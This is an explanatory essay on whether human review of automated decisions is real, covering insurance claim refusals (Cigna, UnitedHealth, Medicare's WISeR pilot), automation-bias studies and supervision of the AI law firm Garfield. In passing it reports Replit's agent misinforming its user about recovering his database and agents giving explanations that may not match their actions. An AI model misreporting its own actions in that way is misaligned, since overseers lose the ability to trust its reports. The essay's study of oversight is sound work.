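Of the work agents do, payments and some software changes are the most like trading. A company can cap what an agent spends in a day, or stop it when it has deleted more than a hundred records. The company can also add the control that Knight lacked, a comparison of what leaves the system with what entered it. Two payments against one purchase order, or three renewals after one request, indicate a fault however confident the agent is.

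Clinical, legal and insurance decisions have no such signal for the most important error, a wrong judgement in a case that looks normal. The harm may appear weeks later and affect one person at a time. A sudden rise in refused claims could justify a halt, but an agent that wrongly refuses the same 5% of claims every month would not cause a rise. Only a review of individual cases or a complaint from a patient or client would reveal the mistake.

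## Health insurance claims: whether human review is real

A patient whose insurer wrongly refuses a claim may pay the bill, so the mistake can go unnoticed. The usual safeguard is review by a doctor the insurer employs, which many American states require before an insurer refuses a claim on medical grounds. Some insurers have given these doctors software that picks out the claims to refuse. The safeguard then depends on c, the share of errors that a reviewer catches, which can be close to zero even if a doctor has signed every refusal.

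### Cigna and UnitedHealth

*How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (ProPublica, 2023) reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest American insurers, refused over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna's system, PXDX (short for procedure-to-diagnosis), checks claims against a list of the tests and treatments that the company accepts for each illness, and sends those that don't match to a company doctor for refusal. Former Cigna doctors said that they signed these refusals in batches without opening the patient's file, and that signing fifty took about ten seconds.

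Refusing 300,000 claims at 1.2 seconds each takes 100 hours. At five minutes each, it would take 25,000 hours, or full-time work for about 75 doctors over the two months.

Before PXDX, a nurse and then a doctor looked at a claim before Cigna refused it, which could cost a few hundred dollars in staff time. Cigna therefore paid many small claims without question. The cost of review had protected patients by accident, and refusing small claims became profitable once a refusal needed only a signature. In 2014 Cigna estimated that adding one nerve test to the list would lead to 17,800 refusals a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal, which is probably less than a proper review would have cost.

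In one case, Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a patient's vitamin D deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read the file and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. The company expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PXDX refusal.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors reject claims without examining them. It told Becker's that PXDX speeds up payment for routine, low-cost screenings (*Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*). It also said the reviews happen after treatment, so they don't stop anyone from getting care. They can still leave a patient with the bill. Alan Muney, a former Cigna executive who led the development of PXDX, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse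 reviews these claims. He defended the system as a cheap way to identify claims that the company had a right to refuse.

In July 2023, patients filed a class action in federal court in Sacramento, arguing that California law required Cigna to examine each claim individually (Associated Press, 2023). Their *Third Amended Complaint* (2024) relies on ProPublica's figures. In March 2025, the judge dismissed some of the lawsuit's claims and let others proceed.

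A similar case concerns nH Predict, a program from a subsidiary of UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer. It estimates how long an older patient will need nursing-home care after leaving hospital, by comparing the patient with millions of earlier ones. A lawsuit filed in November 2023 alleges that UnitedHealth stopped paying when the predicted stay ended, even if the patient's own doctors disagreed. The health news site STAT reported that managers told staff to keep stays within 1% of the prediction. UnitedHealth replied that the program helps families and care homes plan and does not make coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of good faith to continue. Neither ruling decided whether the insurers had broken the law.

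Neither program is an agent, but a doctor who signs without reading gives the software much the same authority an agent would have. The review also seems to have had a different weakness at each company. Cigna's doctors had too little time to notice an error. If the reports about UnitedHealth are right, its staff could see that a patient wasn't ready to go home but weren't free to act on it.

### How WISeR divides the decision

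Traditional Medicare, the US government's insurance for people over 65 or with disabilities, has rarely required doctors to get approval before treating a patient. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) began a six-year pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It covers more than a dozen services, including steroid injections into the spine, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds. A doctor can request prior authorisation, a provisional confirmation that Medicare will cover the treatment, or treat the patient first and wait for a review before payment. In each state, a private technology company handles both the requests and the reviews.

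Suppose a doctor in Texas requests an injection for a patient with back pain. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) has a company compare the patient's records with Medicare's existing coverage rules, using both software and clinicians. If the request meets the rules, the company approves it for 120 days. If the request doesn't seem to meet them, a clinician must do a medical review and confirm this before the company refuses it. CMS expects an answer within three days, or two if waiting could endanger the patient's life or health.

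The guide also lets a company refuse a request because of technical errors, but doesn't make clear whether a clinician has to review those refusals. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* requires a licensed clinician to do a medical review for every refusal.

After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request any number of times and ask to speak to a reviewing clinician. But the law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that a formal appeal is possible only after the doctor has given the treatment and submitted a claim. To get an outside opinion, the doctor or patient therefore has to risk paying for the treatment.

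The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in May 2026 that CMS "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims to the companies (Hanson, 2026, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*). It also found that CMS should have sent Congress the notice launching the pilot before it took effect.

Doctors can earn an exemption from these reviews by making at least ten requests in an assessment period and having at least 90% of them approved. The company may then ask for records on no more than ten claims a year. As with the stages in Utah, ten cases are weak evidence, because a doctor whose requests meet the rules only 80% of the time has a 38% chance of getting at least nine of ten approved.

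### How the companies earn money

A company earns nothing for an approval. For each refusal that stands, CMS pays

average cost of the service × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier.

The discount removes savings that Medicare's ordinary contractors would have made anyway. The quality multiplier is 100%, 95% or 90%, depending partly on how accurate and prompt the company's decisions are. If a service costs $1,000 and the discount is 4%, the company earns $240 for a refusal with the top quality score and $216 with the lowest. A company with the lowest score could make up the difference by issuing 11% more refusals that stand. A document in the Congressional Record (2026) explains that CMS pays the ordinary contractors what their reviews cost, so they have no such incentive.

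CMS argues that other rules discourage wrong refusals. A company gets at most one payment per patient for each service, bears the cost of resubmissions, and loses its payment if a resubmission or an appeal succeeds. These rules depend on doctors contesting refusals. If the company wrongly refuses 100 requests and doctors successfully contest 60, it still earns $9,600 from the other 40. A clinician who stops a wrong refusal therefore costs the company money, unless the doctor would have contested it or a CMS audit would have found it. Audits matter most because they can find wrong refusals that nobody contests. CMS can also withhold payment from a company or remove it from the pilot for poor accuracy.

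### The first ten months

Treatment has fallen under the pilot. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) summarises a study by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett, who compared the six pilot states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. Between January and June 2026, spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0% relative to other states, and the pilot's other services fell by 19.5%. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports no significant change in services outside the pilot, which makes it likely that the pilot caused the fall.

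Neprash said the study can't show whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. The drop in care also includes treatments that doctors stopped requesting because of the paperwork or the wait. Reviewers can't correct mistakes in those cases because they never receive a request.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued CMS for records of the pilot. The records show that two of the companies refused over 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. One request went unanswered for 83 days. CMS wrote to four of the six companies about problems in the same period. It told the New Jersey company that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, and told Virtix that its refusals showed patterns "that raise questions". In an April survey of 16 hospitals in Washington state, approval alone took four to eight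 weeks for procedures that used to take about two weeks.

The New Jersey company accepted full responsibility and said it had fixed most causes of its backlog. The Arizona company said its problems were technical and had not affected clinical review. Hanson notes that the letters don't show whether anyone lost necessary care. In *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026), the EFF used a second batch of records to call for stronger legal limits on automated government decisions.

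The approval figures from Texas are hard to interpret. AASM, a sleep medicine association, cites a Washington Post analysis in which 62% of requests were approved at first and 84% after human review. If clinicians produced the increase by overruling the software, they reversed 58% of the cases it had not approved, which would be a sign of real review. But HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare* describes the 62% as approvals on the doctor's first try, so the increase may come mostly from doctors who sent in missing documents. The analysis also compares these rates with a 92% approval rate in Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to traditional Medicare. Some difference is expected because CMS chose the WISeR services for their history of waste.

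Congress has left the pilot running. In July 2026 the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a repeal. The law that funds the programme expires on 11 December.

### Software may approve, but a person must refuse

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, applies a similar rule to private health insurers. Software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may decide that a treatment isn't necessary, after considering the patient's own history and circumstances. Software may still help approve a request immediately. WISeR's rule is worded more loosely in a question-and-answer sheet hosted by Warren County, New Jersey, which rules out refusals made "solely by technology". According to Mondaq's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* (2026), a 2024 federal rule also says that AI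 should not be the sole basis for a medical refusal.

Authority of this kind gives the software more power to approve than to refuse. The main argument for it is that the patient's own doctor has already examined the patient and judged the treatment appropriate, and an automatic refusal overrides that judgement without any new examination. A wrong refusal may also leave someone in pain for months, whereas a wrong approval often costs only money.

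Utah's prescription system has the same asymmetry, since it may renew a drug but passes doubtful cases to a physician. Unlike in insurance, however, the dangerous mistake is a wrong approval, because nobody has recently judged that the patient should keep taking the drug. Automatic approval is safest when a qualified person has already made the clinical decision.

Wrong approvals can do harm in insurance too, because an unnecessary implant exposes the patient to the risks of surgery. The Independent's *Medicare launches pilot program using AI to approve or deny treatment claims*, written by health economists, argues that prior authorisation can help patients by steering them away from unnecessary treatment, but may also delay care they need.

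The inequality for when review is worthwhile also applies to approvals. Suppose 5% of automatic approvals are wrong, a clinician would catch 70% of those, and a review costs $30 including the delay. Reviewing a $1,000 injection then saves $35 on average, barely more than the review costs. Reviewing a $20,000 implant saves $700, before counting any harm to the patient. The asymmetric rule is therefore reasonable for cheap, low-risk treatments, but clinicians should also check approvals of expensive or dangerous ones.

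Wrong approvals are also harder to discover. The patient wanted the treatment and the doctor got paid, so neither has a reason to complain. An insurer that lets software approve claims on its own needs someone to review a random sample of the approvals.

The rule can also fail because software that never denies a request can still influence denials. Cohere Health, the company in Texas, says it uses its technology only to automate approvals and never to deny care. But if the software approves every request it finds acceptable, the clinician knows that it did not approve any of the remaining ones, which amounts to a recommendation to deny them. A company could weaken this signal by adding to the clinician's queue some unmarked requests that the software would have approved. This would also keep showing the clinician what a normal request looks like.

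A long delay can have the same effect as a denial. Before the launch, Innovaccer, the company in Ohio, told CMS that its software wasn't ready and that it would approve all requests until it was. Approving everything gives up the pilot's intended savings but should at least spare patients a wait. Medical providers in Ohio still complained of long delays in March 2026, and one reported cases that had waited over a month and a half for a tracking number. The WISeR guide doesn't treat a late answer as an approval. If requests were approved automatically after three days without an answer, a backlog would cost Medicare money instead of prolonging patients' pain.

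### Whether doctors catch a machine's errors

The preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a 2025 randomised trial of how faulty advice from a language model affects doctors. The researchers gave 44 physicians in Pakistan, all trained in using AI critically, six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. Both groups could consult advice from ChatGPT, but for one group the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three of the cases.

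The physicians given correct advice averaged 84.9%, and those given partly faulty advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 7 to 21. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points.

The trial was small and used written cases, so no patient could come to harm. Errors appeared in half of the cases, far more than most insurers would tolerate from software. Physicians who noticed one error may have become more suspicious of the rest, so they might catch a smaller share of errors in ordinary work, where errors are rarer. The trial also had no group that worked without advice, so it can't show whether physicians would have done better on their own.

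Two older experiments, one of them much larger, point the same way.

| Experiment | Reviewers | Correct when not misled | Correct with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues (2023), hospital diagnosis | 457 clinicians | 73% without advice | 62% |
| Dratsch and colleagues (2023), mammograms | Inexperienced radiologists | 80% with correct advice | 20% |
| Dratsch and colleagues (2023), mammograms | Very experienced radiologists | 82% with correct advice | 45% |

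Jabbour and colleagues, in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave clinicians a deliberately biased model and found that showing them which parts of an X-ray had influenced it did not significantly reduce the harm to their diagnoses. *Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch and colleagues, tested only 27 radiologists, five of them very experienced. Automation bias was large in every experience group, though experience reduced it.

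Insurance reviewers mostly compare a file with written rules, which may make errors easier to notice than in a mammogram. But the doctors in these experiments knew researchers were studying them and had minutes for each case. Testers who approved a coding agent's commands in seconds, without knowing what the study measured, caught only 13.6% of the dangerous ones.

Regular use of AI may also weaken the skill that reviewers need. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced software to point out possible growths during colonoscopies. It compared only colonoscopies done without the software, 795 in the three months before its introduction and 648 in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth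 that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

Bainbridge predicted this kind of decline, but the study wasn't randomised. The patients may have differed between the two periods, and the doctors may have been busier in the second. Three months is also a short time for doctors who had each performed over 2,000 examinations to lose skill. They may instead have become less attentive because they expected the software to help. An insurer would need to know which explanation is right, because practice restores a lost skill but might not change a habit of relying on the machine.

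### Measuring whether review is real

An insurer or regulator can look for several signs that reviewers are only signing.

| Measure | Sign of nominal review | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | Too short to read the file | An open file may still go unread |
| Override rate | Reviewers almost never disagree | Accurate software gives the same result |
| Planted errors | Reviewers miss most of them | Real errors may look different |
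| Appeals | Most refusals fail on appeal | Few patients appeal |

Time per case is the easiest measure to use, and 1.2 seconds is too short for a real review. The measure is less useful when times are less extreme, because an honest reviewer may need only 20 seconds for a clear case. If the insurer sets a minimum of two minutes, reviewers can leave the file open while they do something else.

The override rate is ambiguous in the same way as physicians' agreement rates in Utah. Suppose software recommends 1,000 refusals and reviewers reverse 30. The reviewers caught three-quarters of the software's errors if it was wrong in 40 cases, but only a tenth if it was wrong in 300. A sudden change in the rate is more informative, especially if the software hasn't changed.

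An insurer could measure c directly by planting errors. It would take requests that a panel of doctors agrees it should approve, mark them for refusal, and count how many the reviewers approve. It must use invented patients or stop the refusal letters from going out, so that nobody loses care. The test also needs enough cases to give a precise estimate. If reviewers catch 35 of 50 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 81%. Reviewers who learn to recognise the planted cases will do better on the test than in their normal work.

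Appeals involve real cases, but not a representative sample of them. The lawsuit over nH Predict alleges an error rate above 90%, based on refusals reversed after patients appealed, but also states that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. KFF, a health policy research group, found that patients or doctors appealed 11.7% of Medicare Advantage's prior-authorisation refusals in 2023, and that 81.7% of those appeals succeeded. For every 1,000 refusals, there were therefore 117 appeals and about 96 reversals. The overall error rate could be anywhere from 9.6% to 97.9%, depending on how many of the 883 unappealed refusals were wrong. This range counts every reversal as an error, though some follow from new documents rather than a reviewer's mistake.

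A random sample avoids this problem. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department reported on a sample of refusals from the 15 largest Medicare Advantage insurers during one week of 2019. Doctors and coding experts reviewed the case files and concluded that 13% of the refused prior-authorisation requests had met Medicare's coverage rules. The method is slow and expensive, and experts can disagree about borderline cases, but it includes refusals that patients never appealed. CMS could use the same approach for WISeR and publish each company's error rate.

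### When review works

Wu, Ziems and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Does AI Augment Work?* that oversight is meaningful only if reviewers have the competence, time, information and authority to challenge a system. They add, much as Bainbridge did, that reviewers stay competent only with regular practice. Their framework came out of a workshop and the paper reports no experiments, but some evidence supports parts of it.

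The best large example is a Swedish breast cancer screening trial with about 80,000 women. Lång and colleagues (2023) compared the usual practice, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, with a system in which software assigned low-risk images to one radiologist and high-risk images to two. The radiologists saw the software's risk score and its marks on suspicious areas, but they decided whether to call a woman back. Screening with the software detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 without it. The false alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings with the software.

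The trial shows that people can supervise software at scale without approving whatever it proposes, at least when they see the full image and can overrule it. The trial doesn't show how many of the software's errors the radiologists caught, and better software could account for much of the gain. The clinic used the time it saved on easy cases to keep two readers on the difficult ones. An insurer could likewise assign two reviewers to expensive or disputed refusals.

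It also matters whether reviewers see the software's conclusion before or after reaching their own. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested designs that made 199 people think before relying on a program's advice, for example by making them decide first. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but people liked them less. The participants were ordinary internet users choosing healthier ingredients, so the result may not carry over to doctors. Whether it does would be easy to test in WISeR by hiding the software's conclusion from half of the clinicians until they had recorded their own.

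A proper review that takes ten minutes of a clinician's time at $200 an hour costs about $33, while a WISeR company might earn $240 from one refusal. The company could therefore afford proper review for most services, but it would earn more by rushing reviews. CMS could remove that incentive by paying a fixed fee for each decision, whether the company approves or refuses, and deducting a penalty for every error that a random audit finds.

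## Law firms: the lawyer who answers for the agent's work

Lawyers are more exposed than doctors who review claims for insurers, who are rarely held personally responsible for a wrong refusal. If a solicitor in England puts a false document before a court, the client can sue, the court can impose penalties and the regulator can bring disciplinary proceedings. Under an old professional rule, lawyers can delegate work to juniors and assistants but must supervise it and remain responsible for it. Courts and regulators now apply that rule to AI.

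The clearest English example is Garfield Law, a firm whose AI system does nearly all the work on small debt claims. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, authorised the firm in May 2025.

### A debt claim from invoice to court

Suppose a customer hasn't paid a plumber's invoice for £3,000. Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm* describes what happens when the plumber uses Garfield. He uploads the invoice and any contract. The system checks whether the claim is too old to bring and, if the customer is a company, whether it looks solvent. It then offers a polite reminder for £2 or a letter before action, the formal warning that precedes a claim, for £7.50. The plumber reviews the facts in the letter before it goes out, and the letter includes a notice that Garfield is an AI system. If the customer replies with reasons for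 not paying, the system asks the plumber about them and drafts a response.

If the letters fail, the system drafts a claim form and the particulars, which set out the case. On the podcast *Litigating AI*, Garfield's founder, Philip Young, says that the client approves and pays for these documents, and Garfield then sends them to the court electronically. If the customer ignores the claim, the system applies for a default judgment. If the customer defends it, the system helps with the compulsory mediation and prepares the papers for trial, but a person has to argue the case.

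Young, a former commercial litigator, built the system with Daniel Long, a quantum physicist. They told the American Arbitration Association's *Garfield Law* podcast in August 2025 that it combines language models with a rule-based program, which controls the system and restricts what the models can do. For example, ordinary code checks that a claim is below the £10,000 small claims limit. The system also shows the client the information it extracted from each document, such as which company number on an invoice it identified as the client's, so that the client can correct any errors.

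The SRA set out the following safeguards when it announced the authorisation.

| Safeguard | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Limit on content | The system can't propose case law, where language models often invent sources |
| Client's approval | The system takes a step only if the client has approved it |
| Firm's supervision | The firm monitors the work, more closely in the launch phase |
| Responsibility | Named solicitors answer for everything the system produces |
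| Compensation | The firm holds at least the minimum insurance |

Garfield's system has almost no delegated authority because every step needs prior approval. But the client can check only some of what he approves. The plumber will notice if the letter demands £30,000 instead of £3,000, but probably not if the particulars leave out something he has to prove. He also wants to win, so he may approve a claim that doesn't mention the customer's complaint about a leak. A solicitor can spot the legal gap and owes a duty to the court as well as to the client. Because the plumber and the solicitor know different things, they should be less likely to miss the same errors than Anthropic's testers and its classifier, which tended to miss the same dangerous commands.

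### Checking work that sells for £7.50

When the firm launched, Young checked everything the system produced himself, though the Law Gazette pointed out that he couldn't continue if the service became popular. He told Legal Futures that he would move to checking a sample chosen by risk once he was confident in the results. In a later interview, Legal Futures' *Pioneering AI law firm untroubled by impact of Mazur*, he said that a qualified solicitor, then Young himself, still checked each document before it went out. He said he would hire more solicitors and add automatic checks if the volume became too great.

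These prices make it hard to keep checking every document. The same article mentions a trainee solicitor whose time costs clients £225 an hour. At that rate, the full price of a letter before action would cover two minutes of checking, and the price of the £2 reminder would cover 32 seconds. A firm pays its staff less than it charges for them, but even at a third of the rate, the price of the letter would cover only six minutes, with nothing left for the software.

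The inequality for when review is worthwhile suggests where the solicitor should spend those minutes. Suppose a check takes five minutes, costs £18.75 and catches 70% of errors. If a wrong letter costs £200 to put right, the check pays for itself only when more than 13% of letters are wrong. For claim forms, where an error might cost £2,000, the threshold falls to 1.3%. Young said that letters before action lead to payment or another resolution in 70–80% of cases, and cited official statistics showing that defendants contest only about 2–5%. The firm could therefore check a sample of the letters, require a solicitor to check every claim before it goes to court, and spend most of its time on defended cases.

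Undefended claims still need some checking, because they may get no other review. A court can enter a default judgment for a fixed sum without considering whether the claimant was right. If the system sued over an invoice the customer had already paid, and the customer missed the letters after moving house, the court could order the customer to pay again. As with insurance refusals that patients never appeal, a lack of complaints wouldn't show that the claims were correct.

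### Garfield's record

Garfield won its first trial in May 2026. A hospitality business owed Garfield's client, the freelance consultant Tamires Camal Taquidir, £7,000. The business brought a counterclaim and hired lawyers. Legal Futures' *First court case win for AI-powered law firm* reports that the system drafted the particulars, answered the counterclaim, wrote four witness statements and compiled the trial papers. Garfield then instructed a barrister, Dominic Li, to argue the case. After a three-hour hearing, the judge awarded the full sum and dismissed the counterclaim. Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence-based law firm wins in court* (2026) reports that the client paid Garfield about £400.

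The win is good evidence that the system can produce papers that hold up against professional opponents, but much weaker evidence about how often its papers are wrong. The case depended on what two people had agreed orally, so the client's evidence and the barrister's questions may have mattered more than the drafting. The Law Gazette noted that the judgment is unpublished, so outsiders can't see what the judge relied on.

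It is also unclear how much of the work a solicitor checked. Legal Cheek's *AI law firm wins court case in UK first* (2026) reported that no lawyer handled any of the pre-trial work. This seems to conflict with Young's earlier statement that a solicitor checks every document, unless Legal Cheek meant only that no lawyer drafted anything. If a solicitor did correct the drafts, the corrections mask the system's errors and make it look better than it is. The firm could settle this by publishing how many documents its solicitors changed.

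By June 2026, clients had started more than 600 claims on the platform, and the firm had recovered or resolved over £500,000, by its own count. If opponents contest 2–5% of claims, about 12 to 30 of those 600 would have faced a defence. The total recovered doesn't show how many claims failed, how many demands were wrong, or how many debtors would have paid after a reminder from the client.

For a 2025 Channel 4 documentary, a trainee solicitor and Garfield each prepared court documents for a builder owed £4,500. The trainee took four hours and cost £1,080 including tax, while Garfield took under ten minutes and charged £120. The trainee's supervisor, who didn't know who had written which, preferred the trainee's version because it contained more information, and thought a judge would have to ask questions about Garfield's. The builder said he would choose the cheaper version for a debt that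 size. The test covered only one claim, and the supervisor may have recognised her trainee's style. Still, her criticism points to a risk in letting clients approve the drafts, because clients can correct a wrong fact more easily than they can notice a missing one.

### Opinion 512 and Ayinde

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) applies the profession's existing rules to generative AI. The opinion is advisory, and each state adopts its own version of the association's model rules. Rule 1.1 requires lawyers to be competent, which the opinion interprets as reasonably understanding what a tool can and can't do. Rule 5.1 requires a firm's managers and supervising lawyers to make reasonable efforts to ensure that other lawyers follow the rules, and Rule 5.3 extends this duty to cover help from nonlawyers, including outside suppliers.

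Under Rule 5.3, a lawyer is responsible for an assistant's improper conduct if she ordered or approved it. A manager or supervisor is also responsible if she knew of it while its consequences could still be avoided or reduced, and failed to act. An assistant's mistake alone doesn't make the lawyer guilty of misconduct. If an agent files documents within seconds, a supervisor may never have a chance to intervene, so the question becomes whether she took reasonable care in setting it up.

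According to the opinion, how much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. It says that a lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large set of contracts, for example, may not have to read them all if she has read a smaller set herself and found the tool's summaries of those accurate. This is sensible, but the opinion doesn't say how many she should read. If she reads 50 and finds no errors, the tool could still be wrong on up to 5.8% of contracts at 95% confidence, or 290 out of 5,000. Reading 300 without finding an error would lower that limit to about 1%. The test also helps only if the contracts she reads resemble the rest, because a tool that summarises standard leases well may fail on an unusual one.

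Checking only a sample of legal citations isn't enough, because one invented case can mislead a court. In Ayinde (2025), the High Court in London considered two cases together. In the first, a claim about housing for a homeless man, a barrister had cited five cases that didn't exist. In the second, 18 of the 45 authorities cited didn't exist, and the solicitor had relied on his client's research. The court referred the lawyers to their regulators. It concluded that the barrister's conduct could have justified contempt of court proceedings, but chose not to start them.

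The court said that a lawyer who relies on AI research has the same duty to check it against authoritative sources as one who relies on a trainee's work or an internet search. It also called on those who run law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical measures. *Artificial intelligence in litigation practice post Ayinde and Mazur*, an article by the large law firm CMS, concludes that partners and managers must make sure everyone providing legal services understands their duties when using AI.

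Large firms with plenty of staff to check citations have also failed to do so. Legal Cheek reports that a London court criticised Pinsent Masons in May 2026 over false submissions based on AI, and that the American firm Sullivan & Cromwell admitted to AI errors in a court filing in April. A person can look up a cited case in a few minutes, and software can confirm in seconds that it exists, but reading the case to see whether it supports the argument takes longer. Garfield avoids the problem by leaving out case law, which suits debt claims that depend on facts but wouldn't suit most other litigation.

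### Mazur and the right to conduct litigation

Another set of cases concerned whether solicitors may delegate litigation at all. In England and Wales, only authorised people may "carry on the conduct of litigation", and anyone else who does so commits a crime. In Mazur v Charles Russell Speechlys, an employee who wasn't an authorised solicitor had done much of the litigation work on a claim for unpaid legal fees. In September 2025 the High Court ruled that such an employee could support a solicitor but couldn't conduct litigation, even under supervision.

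The ruling threatened many firms that handle large numbers of claims with few solicitors, and it also raised a question about Garfield. Young replied that his software isn't a person under the Legal Services Act and so can't conduct litigation, and that a solicitor oversees every case. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, asked the SRA for urgent advice on AI, according to Legal Futures' *Law Society calls for urgent SRA advice on impact of Mazur*.

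On 31 March 2026 the Court of Appeal reversed the High Court's decision. Its official summary, *CILEX and others v. Mazur and others* (2026), explains that "conduct of litigation" refers to the tasks, while "carry on" refers to directing, controlling and taking responsibility for them. A solicitor who keeps responsibility for the work and properly supervises it may therefore delegate any of the tasks to an unauthorised employee, and the solicitor is still the one carrying on the litigation.

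The supervision the court requires depends on the circumstances. Sometimes the solicitor must approve an action before it happens. For routine work, regular meetings and checks on a sample of the employee's work may be enough. According to Brick Court Chambers, the court rejected the SRA and the Law Society's argument that a solicitor must specifically approve what an unauthorised person does. One of the chambers' barristers appeared in the case for the Legal Services Board, which oversees the regulators. Supervision must still be real. Civil Litigation Brief's *Mazur Matters 58* (2026) quotes the court's warning that an unauthorised person still commits an offence if she isn't in reality acting on the solicitor's behalf, and advises firms to record their arrangements fully.

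The decision concerns people, but parts of it also matter for software. The parties largely agreed that sending letters before a claim, corresponding with the other side and gathering evidence probably don't count as conducting litigation. Most of Garfield's work consists of these tasks. Starting the claim in court and formally serving documents do count, so Garfield most clearly needs a solicitor's authority when it sends the claim form.

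The court's flexible standard also supports Young's plan to move from checking all of an agent's work to checking a sample. But it doesn't authorise the move, because the court left the details to regulators and was thinking of employees whom a solicitor can meet and question. Before relying on sampling, a firm should have evidence that the agent's errors are rare and that the sample would reveal a change in the error rate.

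The court also distinguished earlier cases in which people without lawyers had handed their litigation to unauthorised helpers. People may conduct their own cases but have no right to delegate them to such a helper. Suppose a company with no solicitors sells an agent that files claims for its users. Young's argument about software would not be enough to show that only the user had conducted the litigation, because the company is a legal person even if its software isn't, and a court could ask whether the company had taken responsibility for the tasks. Young told the American Arbitration Association that a business has to be regulated to do what Garfield does.

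The SRA updated its supervision guidance on 12 June 2026, according to its *News archive*, and New Law Journal reports that the new version covers AI. RPC's *Lawyers Covered* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, advised firms with few solicitors and many unqualified staff to review how they work, naming debt collection among the areas most affected. In August the SRA published a warning notice on AI after receiving 42 reports of possible misuse in a year. Its investigations concern false citations, supervision and breaches of confidentiality. The SRA continues to encourage the use of AI and, according to the International Bar Association's *Future of law*, authorised a second AI firm, LawFairy, in February 2026.

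### How an agent differs from a junior

Comparing an AI agent to a junior lawyer gives courts a simple answer to who is responsible, but it can mislead a firm about how to supervise the agent. A supervisor relies on more than reading a junior's drafts. She can ask questions, teach and warn, and she knows that the junior also has something to lose.

| A junior | An agent | What can take its place |
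|---|---|---|
| Explains a decision | Generates an explanation that may not match what it did | Records of actions, links to sources |
| Learns from correction | May repeat the error, or change after an update | Tests repeated after every change |
| Can lose a job or the right to qualify | Has no career to protect | Withdrawal of authority, vendor's liability |
| Has a personal duty to act honestly | Has no legal duties | Duties of the solicitor and the firm |

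Records can be better than a junior's memory. Long says that Garfield's system tracks everything users do and which route each claim takes, whereas information in an ordinary firm is often scattered. If a letter demands the wrong sum, the firm should be able to trace the figure to a line on the invoice. The record shows what the agent did, but not always why. The supervisor shouldn't rely on asking the agent to explain, given that Replit's agent misinformed its user about whether he could recover his database.

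A supervisor who explains a limitation period to a trainee can expect the trainee to recognise related problems, but correcting one of an agent's drafts may change nothing in the next case. But correcting a rule in Garfield's fixed program corrects it for every client at once. The firm says it spends more time testing the system than building it. It does this partly by having a language model play clients with various debts, and it can rerun those tests after an update.

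If a trainee misunderstands how to calculate interest, the error affects her own files, but the same error in an agent could affect all 600 claims. Supervising an agent therefore means reading individual drafts, looking for patterns across cases, and being able to stop work on all of them.

Professional discipline has no close replacement for an agent. The threat of losing a career gives a junior lawyer a reason to admit a mistake and to refuse an improper instruction. A firm can withdraw an agent's permission, which protects later clients, but the prospect doesn't deter the agent as it would a person. Insurance pays a client after the injury. It can encourage prevention if insurers charge careless firms more, but they need years of claims to identify those firms.

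### Whether one lawyer should carry the blame

Most regulators and courts want responsibility to stay wholly with the professional. A client who loses a case because of a missed deadline shouldn't have to find out whether the solicitor, the software company or the model's developer made the mistake. The solicitor also chose to use the tool and was paid for the work. Crispin Passmore, a former SRA official, told Legal IT Insider's *Garfield.Law* that AI is a tool without legal personality, and that clients make contracts with people or firms. On this view, letting lawyers blame the software would also give them less reason to check it.

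Akber Datoo, who runs a legal technology company and co-chairs the Law Society's Technology and Law Committee, accepts that people remain responsible. But he warns that the lawyer may become a "fuse", a part designed to fail when the system is under strain. If software chooses the next step, drafts the document and triggers the filing, a lawyer who signs with little time or understanding takes the blame for decisions they did not make. He wants supervisors to have the ability, authority and time to challenge the system.

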